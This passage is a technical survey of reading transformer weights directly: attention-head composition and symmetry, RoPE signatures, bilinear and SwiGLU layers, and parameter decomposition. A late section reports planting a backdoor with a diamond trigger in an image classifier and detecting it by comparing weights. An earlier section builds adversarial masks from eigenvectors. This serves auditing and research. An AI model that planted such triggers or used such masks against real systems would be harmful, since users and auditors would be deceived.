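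In the two-layer model from "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the composition scores suggested that a previous-token head feeds the keys of the induction heads. After a bug in the code behind the paper's diagram was later corrected, the scores still showed this connection but also showed others, including one from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

These scores have worked less well in larger models. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports that heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random ones. Splitting each matrix into its singular components and scoring those separately gave a much clearer signal, because a connection that uses only one of 64 components hardly changes the score for the whole matrix.

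A related problem is that the composition score gives extra weight to directions with large singular values. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) addresses this with a projection kernel, which sums the squared cosines of the angles between the subspace one head writes to and the subspace another reads from, so the singular values don't affect it. For GPT-2 Small, the sum lies between 0 and 64, and two random subspaces would average $64^2/768$, or about 5.3.

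They tested whether the strongest links involved the 36 heads with known roles, mainly in the task with Mary and John. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The 36 heads are a quarter of the model's total, so a random ranking would get about 0.25, barely below the composition score. But the projection kernel missed some known connections, such as those from the induction heads to the keys of heads later in the circuit.

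The kernel did lead to one discovery. Head 7 in layer 4 had strong links with many earlier and later heads, which suggested that it passes information along at a single position. The researchers had to run text to confirm this, and they found that each position attended mostly to itself.

### What algebra guarantees and what training adds

Migliarini examined the symmetric part of one GPT-2 head's weight matrix, found that 33 of its 64 largest eigenvalues were negative, and proposed that negative eigenvalues explain why the head suppresses repetition. O'Desky later found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in each of the 9,512 heads, and proved why this happens.

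In a head with a single dimension, the query weights are one vector $q$ and the key weights one vector $k$. The score of a vector $x$ with itself is then

$$(q^T x)(k^T x) = \tfrac14\left[\left((q+k)^T x\right)^2 - \left((q-k)^T x\right)^2\right]$$

The first square raises the score and the second lowers it. If the query and key directions are all independent, each further dimension adds another such pair, so a GPT-2 head with 64 dimensions has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues regardless of what it has learned. Migliarini counted only the largest 64 of these 128 eigenvalues.

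Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. Positive eigenvalues outweighed negative ones in 57% of heads, negative outweighed positive in 14%, and the rest were nearly balanced. These proportions varied greatly between models. Negative eigenvalues outweighed positive ones in 39% of heads in DistilGPT-2 and 0.3% in OPT-350M. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of heads were more symmetric than the random baseline. O'Desky writes that such measures are useful for classifying heads but don't by themselves identify what a head computes.

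*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) links the symmetry of the QK matrix to what a model learns to predict. When training uses token $j$ to predict token $i$, it adds a multiple of $x_i x_j^T$ to the matrix. A model such as BERT fills in missing words from the text on both sides, so the same pair also contributes a multiple of $x_j x_i^T$, and the sum is roughly symmetric. A model that predicts the next token uses each pair in only one order, which the paper shows should give the matrix more large columns than large rows.

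Their measurements on many model families, including BERT, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral, matched both predictions. They also trained BERT-like models that started with symmetric QK matrices. The four-layer models reached the ordinary models' final loss with 26% to 73% less training, and the twelve-layer models with 0% to 35% less.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Saponati and colleagues compared next-token models with BERT-like ones, while O'Desky compared next-token models with random matrices. Saponati and colleagues also used one matrix per layer, the sum of its heads' matrices, so opposite asymmetries in different heads can cancel. O'Desky notes that nobody has explained why heads in next-token models tend towards symmetry.

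### Removing half of each head

Finding out which half of the matrix a head depends on requires removing each half in turn. Li Hengyu did this for seven models in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*. GPT-2 Small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B use learned position vectors, and BLOOM-1b1 uses ALiBi. The other three use RoPE. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B apply it to a quarter of each head's dimensions, and Llama 3 8B applies it to all of them.

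Li compared GPT-2's heads with random matrices that had the same singular values but random directions. Of the 144 heads, 141 differed clearly from this baseline. Previous-token heads tended to have a higher antisymmetric share (correlation +0.47). Heads that attend to repeated tokens (correlation −0.59) and induction heads (correlation −0.50) tended to have a lower one.

Li predicted that induction heads would be directional, but they aren't, probably because a previous-token head has already shifted the information by one position, so the induction head only has to look for a match. The composition scores supported this explanation. For each of six induction heads, three in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-410M, the known previous-token head ranked first among 60 to 176 earlier heads.

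Li removed either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part of the QK matrix in one GPT-2 head at a time, measured the loss on ordinary text, and added up the increases over all heads. The increases summed to 2.60 for the symmetric parts and 0.39 for the antisymmetric parts, a ratio of 6.7. Removing the antisymmetric part of any single head raised the loss by at most 0.02.

On repeated random tokens, however, the antisymmetric parts of a few heads mattered a great deal. Removing this part from one induction head raised the loss from 0.21 to 1.77, so the typical probability of the right token fell from 81% to 17%. Removing it from the main previous-token head raised the loss by about half. Neither effect was visible in the average over ordinary text.

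None of the spectral numbers that Li tried predicted which heads would need their antisymmetric part. All the correlations were about 0.1 or less, and even the size of that part did not help predict this.

### Position schemes leave different marks

The strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2 have fairly symmetric query-key matrices, even though they attend in only one direction. Because GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, these heads only need to match neighboring positions. This rule matches both the previous and the next token, but the model can't attend to later tokens, so the head attends to the previous one.

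RoPE works by rotation instead. A matrix that rotates vectors within a plane has complex eigenvalues, so Li measured each head's rotational share, the total size of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts divided by the total size of the eigenvalues. Li then took each model's five strongest previous-token heads and recorded their median rank among all its heads, from 0 for the lowest share to 1 for the highest:

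| model | position scheme | median rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | learned vectors | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned vectors | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | RoPE (25%) | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE (25%) | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE (100%) | 0.79 |

The separation is complete, but there are only 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, so chance alone would produce it once in 35 times (p = 0.029). That is the lowest p-value possible with seven models split this way. ALiBi and full RoPE are also represented by only one model each.

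In the RoPE models, these previous-token heads stayed near the random value of about 0.61, while the typical head dropped to between 0.40 and 0.45, so a high rank doesn't mean that training added rotation.

Li also tested the rotation directly. For one pair of dimensions with frequency $\theta$, the score at distance $\Delta$ is proportional to

$$\cos(\theta\Delta - \varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\cos\theta\Delta + \sin\varphi\,\sin\theta\Delta$$

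where $\varphi$ is the angle between key and query. The cosine term is the same one step back and one step ahead, so only the sine term distinguishes the two. In the earlier example, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are both 1 radian, removing the sine term lowers the score one step back from 1 to 0.29, below the 0.54 at the current token.

Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time. In each of the three RoPE models, induction suffered most when Li removed them from one of the two strongest previous-token heads, as Li had predicted. Removing them from that head raised the loss on repeated tokens from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama. For at least 92% of heads, removing the terms had almost no effect.

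Li overstates the effect by describing this as destroying induction. In Pythia-410M, the typical probability of the right token fell from 59% to 11%, and in Llama from 74% to 40%. Both are still far above chance for random tokens, perhaps because other heads also contribute to induction.

### Training finds another route

Li followed Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M through 22 training checkpoints each. Every head started at the random baseline. Between steps 512 and 1,000, attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 in the head that became the previous-token head, and its rotational signature appeared in the same interval. Before then, nothing in the spectrum identified this head. The typical head's rotational share fell below the baseline only afterwards.

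To test whether a model needs these structures, Li trained small two-layer models under constraints. In each sequence, a random rule usually determined each token from the one before it. The rule changed between sequences, so the models had to use induction. Some runs penalized the antisymmetric part until it almost vanished, and others penalized RoPE's sine terms. Li ran each setting five times.

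Every model eventually learned the task equally well, but the constraints slowed learning. Forcing symmetry on models with learned positions delayed induction from 600 to 1,740 training steps, or 2.9 times as long. With RoPE, induction took 1.7 times as long with forced symmetry and 1.4 times as long without the sine terms. In the runs without sine terms, the previous-token head developed a different positional kernel that still peaked one step back. Such a kernel has an equal peak one step ahead, but the model can't attend to the next token.

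The RoPE models with symmetric matrices attended to the previous token just as the unconstrained ones did. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ does not include RoPE's sine terms, so a head can be strongly directional even when that product is symmetric, and inspecting the product alone would miss this. Ablating a structure in a trained model shows that this model depends on it, but these runs show that another model could do the same job without it.

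### From types to words

With RoPE, a better summary compares the head's matrices at different distances. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, writes $M_\Delta$ for the matrix at distance $\Delta$ and averages

$$\frac{\|M_\Delta - M_0\|^2}{\|M_0\|^2}$$

over the distances 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to the longest text the model accepts. A head with a value of zero can't respond to any of these distances, whatever the text. A head with a high value could, but may not.

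In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with low values tended to be induction heads (correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the lowest 7% to 30% of heads, depending on the model. In Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads, that still leaves about 300 candidates. Bento treats a low value as necessary for induction but not sufficient. A low value can narrow the search, but finding the induction heads still requires running text.

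We can't tell which words a head matches from numbers such as the singular values, eigenvalues and antisymmetric share of its matrix $M$. For any rotation $R$ of the residual stream, the matrix $R M R^T$ has the same numbers as $M$, and it gives the rotated vectors $Rx$ and $Ry$ the score that $M$ gave to $x$ and $y$. If $R$ swaps the directions for countries with those for colors, a head that matched countries with $M$ will match colors with $R M R^T$.

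To link a head's weights to words, a method has to use the vectors that the model assigns to those words, as the copying test does. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) describes a simple method that multiplies the OV matrix's singular vectors by the embedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Such lists can mislead. Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the tokens closest to each head's output subspace, and one head's list contained many political words. But when they measured the heads' outputs on a large collection of text, they couldn't establish that this head makes such words more likely.

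A stricter approach starts from pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals, and checks how many of them a head's OV matrix links. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) counts a head as implementing a relation if it links at least 15% of the pairs. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed for at least one relation, as did 5 random matrices. In five other models, no random matrix passed. The test can find only relations chosen in advance, and it describes what a head writes after attending, not which words make it attend.

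## What do gated layers compute when they multiply two signals?

An attention head multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another. The MLPs of most current language models also multiply, but both factors come from the same vector, the residual stream at one position. Researchers call such an MLP a gated linear unit (GLU). It computes

$$\text{GLU}(x) = P\,\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big)$$

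$W$ and $V$ each turn $x$ into a list with one number per neuron. The activation function $\sigma$ transforms each entry of the second list, $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and $P$ writes the result back to the stream. Each number in the transformed second list acts as a gate because it sets how much of the matching number in the first list passes. In the version called SwiGLU, the activation function is Swish, $\sigma(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen as models that use SwiGLU.

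A bilinear layer is a GLU without $\sigma$. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that this makes the layer much easier to analyze. In an ordinary MLP with ReLU activation, a neuron passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. This is the same as multiplying $Wx$ by a list of ones and zeros, but finding where the ones are requires running the layer. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is $Vx$, which is linear in the input. Sharkey hoped that researchers could then study the rules by which a layer builds its features instead of listing the features, because there may be an enormous number of them.

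### One matrix for each output direction

Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the two input weight vectors of neuron $a$. In a bilinear layer, the neuron's activity is

$$(w_a^T x)(v_a^T x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\, x_i x_j$$

so $b_{aij} = w_{ai} v_{aj}$ is the strength with which input coordinates $i$ and $j$ interact in that neuron. These numbers form a third-order tensor, which is a table with three indices where a matrix has two.

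To explain one output, a researcher chooses a direction $u$ in the residual stream, such as the direction that raises the score of a particular word. Neuron $a$ contributes to it in proportion to $c_a = u^T p_a$, where $p_a$ is column $a$ of $P$. Adding up the neurons gives

$$\sum_a c_a\, (w_a^T x)(v_a^T x) = x^T Q\, x, \qquad Q = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^T$$

This is a bilinear form with the same vector on both sides, or a quadratic form. Since $x_1 x_2$ equals $x_2 x_1$, only the sum of $Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ matters, so we can replace $Q$ with its symmetric part. The antisymmetric part, which makes an attention score depend on which token is the query, contributes nothing here. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and perpendicular eigenvectors $e_k$ of length 1, so

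$$x^T Q\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (e_k^T x)^2$$

Each term squares the input's component along one direction and multiplies the result by a fixed number. The terms add up exactly to the output on every input, without the error term that a sparse dictionary leaves.

### The smallest gate

Suppose the output is just $x_1 x_2$. Then

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

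The eigenvalues are +½ for the direction (1, 1) and −½ for the direction (1, −1). After scaling both directions to length 1, the output is a difference of two squares:

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac14 (x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14 (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | first term | second term | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

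The gate consists of both eigenvectors together. The direction (1, 1) alone does not represent the feature "both signals are on", because its term is already 0.25 when only one signal is on. The output is zero in that case only because the other eigenvector's term cancels it.

The signs are also easy to misread. An eigenvalue's sign determines whether its term raises or lowers the output, but an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, since the input's dot products with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same square. Because the off-diagonal entry ½ of $Q$ is positive, the interaction between the two signals raises the output when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

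Every neuron in a bilinear layer is a gate of this kind or close to it. If $c_a = 1$, its two eigenvalues are

$$\tfrac12\left(w_a^T v_a \pm |w_a|\,|v_a|\right)$$

When the two weight vectors are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are equal in size and opposite in sign, as they are for $x_1 x_2$. When the vectors are parallel, one eigenvalue is zero and the neuron squares one signal.

### Pen strokes and overfitting

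In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested this analysis on image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. They trained one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they took the direction that raises the digit's score, computed its matrix $Q$ from the weights, and drew the eigenvectors as images.

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors mostly detected evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, the top eigenvectors detected edges, such as those of the gap between trouser legs.

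The negative terms can determine the answer. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 raised the scores of those digits about equally. The model classified the image as a 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 less than the scores for 6 and 8.

The top eigenvectors were similar in models trained from different random starting points, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and keeping only a handful per digit barely reduced accuracy. Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear model on a task with a known answer, in which the label depends on whether an image resembles either a particular "1" or its negative. The model had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed this similarity. The task comes from a public challenge that others had solved with a hint and a good deal of manual work. The challenge's original network wasn't bilinear,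 so Pearce and colleagues solved an easier version.

The eigenvectors also showed overfitting. In models trained without regularization, the eigenvectors had large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits almost never have ink. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In an earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), adding noise to the inputs of every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Input noise concentrated each eigenvector on fewer pixels but increased the number of eigenvectors that mattered. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced that number. Dropout, another common remedy for overfitting, hardly changed the eigenvectors.

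To show that the eigenvectors affect the model's answers, the researchers used them to build adversarial masks, patterns that push the model towards a chosen wrong digit when added to an image. A mask that simply copies one eigenvector may also activate others, so they computed a pattern whose product with the chosen eigenvector is 1 and whose product with the other top eigenvectors is 0. The masks lowered accuracy far more than randomly shuffled versions did, even in a model trained with noise. For a model trained without noise, a mask built only from edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images also worked. They built the masks from the weights, without running the model on any image.

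### A gate for "not good"

The residual stream is a sum, so a bilinear MLP that multiplies two linear projections of it produces a term for every pair of contributions. Sharkey wrote out these terms for a one-layer transformer, including those that combine the current token with a token that a head attended to.

*Weight-based Decomposition* finds such pairs in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights for predicting a quotation mark paired a verb such as "say" or "whisper" with a comma or colon. The rule needs both parts because a comma alone rarely introduces speech.

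Pearce and colleagues later studied a six-layer TinyStories model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the MLPs' inputs and outputs because the middle layers of deeper models have no ready-made output directions. One output feature, which they call the not-good feature, is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. They computed how strongly each pair of input features drives it.

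The strongest pairs combined a feature for negation with one that predicts negative words such as "bad". Neither kind had much effect by itself. If the model is about to predict "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead. The matrix for this output had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, similar to the ±½ of the smallest gate, and each contributes one term to the output. A sentiment feature alone adds about equally to both terms, which cancel, but adding a negation feature makes the positive term larger than the negative one. The sum of the two terms correlated at 0.66 with the output feature's actual activity, and at 0.76 when that feature was active.

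They chose this example because it was clear, so they also measured how well a few eigenvectors predict output features in general. They used the TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On texts where a feature was active, predictions from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activity. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. But a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variance, so much of a typical feature's activity still depends on the remaining eigenvectors.

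These figures also depend on how long the dictionary was trained. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A computation can therefore look complicated because the researcher chose a poor output direction. The method also needs data in deep models, since the autoencoder learns its directions from text.

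### Perpendicular eigenvectors, overlapping features

The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular, but features in superposition are not. Suppose an output responds to two features with directions $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and computes $(f_1^T x)^2 + (f_2^T x)^2$. Then

$$Q = f_1 f_1^T + f_2 f_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 1.6 for the direction (2, 1) and 0.4 for (1, −2). The first direction is proportional to the sum of the two features and the second to their difference. The top eigenvector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each feature, so someone who labeled it from examples would probably see a blend of both.

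Such blends can also occur without overlap, when an eigenvalue repeats. If an output is $x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$, the eigenvalue +½ occurs twice, and both (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) are eigenvectors for it, though (1, 1, 1, 1) mixes two unrelated gates. The same problem arose with the singular vectors of attention heads that match many words equally strongly.

The one-layer TinyStories model shows signs of such mixing. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg examined the direction for "swim" minus the average of other verbs. Most of the eigenvectors for this direction seemed to have one meaning, such as an aquatic animal as the subject. But the strongest positive one responded both to "love to", which a verb can follow, and to putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit".

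The terms still add up to the output, so these problems affect only the labels. A researcher who already has a dictionary can skip the eigenvectors and compute the interaction $f^T Q\, g$ for each pair of features $f$ and $g$, as Pearce and colleagues did for the not-good feature. This doesn't remove the overlap either. In the example above, $f_1^T Q f_2$ is 1.2, although the rule contains no product of the two features. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning to the tensor itself, which would allow directions that aren't perpendicular. They expect perpendicular directions to be hardest to interpret when many eigenvalues are large.

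### Reading several layers at once

Stacking bilinear layers raises the degree of the polynomial. Two layers multiply up to four inputs together, and three layers up to eight. *Weight-based Decomposition* analyzes stacked layers by treating each eigenvector of a later layer as an output direction for the layer before it. With 300 dimensions, two layers give 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per output, and three would give 27 million.

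Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues avoided this growth by analyzing the network as a whole (*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, 2025). At each layer, their algorithm keeps the directions that matter most to the final output and discards the rest. They trained a three-layer model with 256 dimensions to classify photographs of house numbers, and it reached about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

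Analyzing each layer separately would have missed most of this. At four points in the network, separate decompositions gave between 83 and 229 dimensions that matter, by one measure, while the whole-network method gave between 2 and 13. In the first two layers, about 90% of the remaining interactions, by size, involved the constant input that serves as a bias. Multiplying by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly added patterns together, and most of the gating happened in the last layer. The computation might be more complicated in a deeper model or on a harder task.

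Attention can be bilinear too. One version replaces the softmax with the product of two attention patterns, each computed from its own queries and keys, so the entire transformer becomes a polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses this polynomial form to compare whole networks. It extends cosine similarity from vectors to the tensors that describe the networks, without writing out the tensors, which would be far too large. If the symmetric parts of two tensors match up to a positive scale factor, the networks compute the same function up to that factor, even if their neurons look different.

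They tested the method by planting a backdoor in a one-layer house-number classifier. During a later phase of training, 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the corner and the label 9. The classifier then called 96% of images with the diamond a 9, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers measured how sharply each kind of comparison separated the models saved before the backdoor from those saved after it:

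| comparison | separation |
|---|---|
| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| cosine similarity of the weight matrices | 0.15 |
| tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison is the clearest, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity works without that knowledge and also pointed to the affected digit, though it required earlier, clean versions of the same model for comparison. Because the score is equivalent to an average over random inputs, it can also register differences that would not appear on any real image.

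The researchers applied the same measure to a two-layer transformer trained on text. The measure distinguished stages of training that the other measures didn't clearly separate, but it didn't show which components were responsible for the changes.

### What it costs to drop the activation function

Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models with about 30 million parameters on TinyStories. After the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which needed 6% less data to match the bilinear model. After the same training time, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU. In the house-number experiments, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

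In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each pairing of a bilinear or SwiGLU MLP with bilinear or standard attention. The two MLP types did about equally well. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one, despite having 10% more parameters. In smaller models, the bilinear variants did much worse, perhaps because others had tuned the training settings for standard models of that size. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention.

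Converting an existing model is cheaper than training a new one. Swish has a more general form,

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

which is the usual function at $\beta = 1$ and a straight line, $z/2$, at $\beta = 0$. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had kept its activation function, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking. This training used a tiny fraction of the 3 trillion tokens on which TinyLlama was originally trained.

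However, the conversion changed the weights, so an explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original. For an auditor assessing a model already in use, the conversion helps only if someone shows that both models compute their answers in the same way, or if the converted model replaces the original.

### How much carries over to SwiGLU?

Most current models still have an activation function in the gate, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that the interaction tensor then no longer exists. The following table compares one neuron of each type:

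| $w^T x$ | $v^T x$ | bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 8.6 |
| −3 | 3 | −9 | −8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | −0.4 |
| −3 | −3 | 9 | 0.4 |

When the gate input $v^T x$ is clearly positive, the SwiGLU neuron's output almost equals the bilinear neuron's. This range matters, since *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that suppressing large positive gate values made trained models worse. When the gate input is clearly negative, the SwiGLU neuron's output is close to zero. So a SwiGLU layer, unlike a bilinear layer, doesn't give the same output for $x$ and $-x$.

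In the *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, Dar used this to relate the two types of layer. Dar defines the strength of an input direction as the size of the output divided by the squared length of the input. Suppose that, for some direction, four bilinear neurons contribute 3, 1, 2 and −1, for a total of 5. If a SwiGLU layer with the same weights receives a very long input in that direction, each gate is almost fully open or fully closed. If the first and last gates are open, the total is 2. Reversing the input closes those gates and opens the other two, for a total of 3. The two totals always add up to the bilinear total, so at least one of them must be half of it or more.

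A direction that is strong in the bilinear layer therefore keeps at least half its strength in the SwiGLU layer, for either the input or its negative. But the proof requires input vectors of unlimited length, and language models normalize the vector before it enters the MLP. Dar also notes that the SwiGLU layer may have stronger directions that the bilinear analysis misses. The bound is a reason to look at the bilinear eigenvectors of a SwiGLU layer, but it doesn't guarantee that those eigenvectors explain the layer.

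In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) instead derived the quadratic function that best approximates an ordinary MLP or GLU, assuming normally distributed inputs. For a ReLU network trained on MNIST, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, and its eigenvectors also looked like digits. They report these results only for simple images, and they had to train the quadratic approximation further after computing it from the formula.

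Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, designed a gate meant to combine readable weights with the performance of SwiGLU. On small image models, its most important eigenvectors had cosine similarities above 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. But because the gate is nonlinear, the eigenvectors no longer add up to the output. On TinyStories, the new gate, SwiGLU and the bilinear layer had losses of 1.902, 1.904 and 1.907, which are too close to show much difference.

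Researchers can also study SwiGLU neurons without treating them as bilinear. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the three weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each neuron reads with two of these vectors, $w$ and $v$, and writes with the third, $p$. In most neurons, $w$ and $v$ were nearly perpendicular, so these neurons resemble the gate $x_1 x_2$ more than a square.

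In Llama 3.2 3B, 25% of neurons wrote in a direction similar to one they read, and up to half did in some earlier layers. More than 80% of these neurons wrote along $w$ but not along $v$, so they strengthen a signal already in the stream when the gate detects something else. In the last few layers of all 12 models, more neurons wrote against the direction they read, which removes a signal.

Perpendicular weight vectors don't always represent different concepts. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), so a neuron can use them as two checks for one concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One neuron in OLMo-7B uses both checks to detect whether the next word might be "well", and its strongest activation was on "Oh". A bilinear neuron with these weights would respond just as strongly to the opposite of the concept, as in the last row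 of the table, whereas a SwiGLU neuron barely responds to it. The activation function therefore makes the double check more specific, which the bilinear eigenvectors would not show.

Even the small negative values of Swish may matter, and treating Swish as a ReLU would miss their effect. For example, one neuron in the last layer usually removes "again" from the prediction. But when "again" is already slightly likely, the gate input is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's output, so the neuron makes "again" more likely.

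Gerstner and Schütze chose their main examples from neurons in the last layers that they expected to be interpretable, and they haven't yet tested the proposed roles by removing neurons. Their method also describes one neuron at a time, whereas the matrix $Q$ for the not-good feature sums contributions from every neuron in its layer.

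## Can the weights be split into parts that each do one job?

The methods so far either analyze a weight matrix whole or split it along directions that a formula supplies, such as singular vectors, which can blend several rules. Parameter decomposition instead uses training to search for the pieces. Most current versions write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, which researchers call subcomponents:

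$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Subcomponent $c$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ the input $x$ contains and outputs $u_c$ scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

Infinitely many sums give the same matrix, so the search needs criteria. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use four:

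- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Any one input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Removing the pieces that an input doesn't need, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Suppose a matrix receives two features that never occur together. It turns the first into $(1, 0)$ and the second into $(0.6, 0.8)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

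When only the first feature is present, the second piece outputs zero, so one piece is enough. The singular value decomposition splits the same matrix into a piece that reads $(1, 1)$ and a piece that reads $(1, -1)$. Both pieces respond to either feature, so even an input with only one feature needs both. The split by feature therefore does better on the second criterion.

### Why "in any combination" matters

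A weaker test would remove all the unneeded pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both count as unneeded under the weaker test. Removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both are needed for the input under the third criterion.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case. The weights are split into one piece for each text in the training data, made to produce the right output on that text, plus a leftover piece so that everything sums to the original weights. Each text needs only one piece, and the output stays right when all the others are removed at once. But the result is a lookup table, which contains no information about how the model computes anything.

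A network with a single weight of 2 shows how the third criterion rules this out. Its inputs are 1 and 3. The lookup table has a piece A = 2 for the first input, a piece B = 2 for the second and a leftover of −2. On the input 1, the right output is 2:

| pieces kept | total weight | output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and leftover | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| A and leftover | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are wrong, even though both keep the only piece this input supposedly needs. A single piece of 2 that both inputs need passes every test.

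The same criterion lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for one text and another set accounts for a second, the two sets together must still work on both, because each text's explanation holds whether or not the extra pieces are present.

### From attributions to random removal

Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered on each input, kept a fixed number of the highest-ranked, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) identified three weaknesses in this method: every component took as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance, and gradients often estimate importance poorly.

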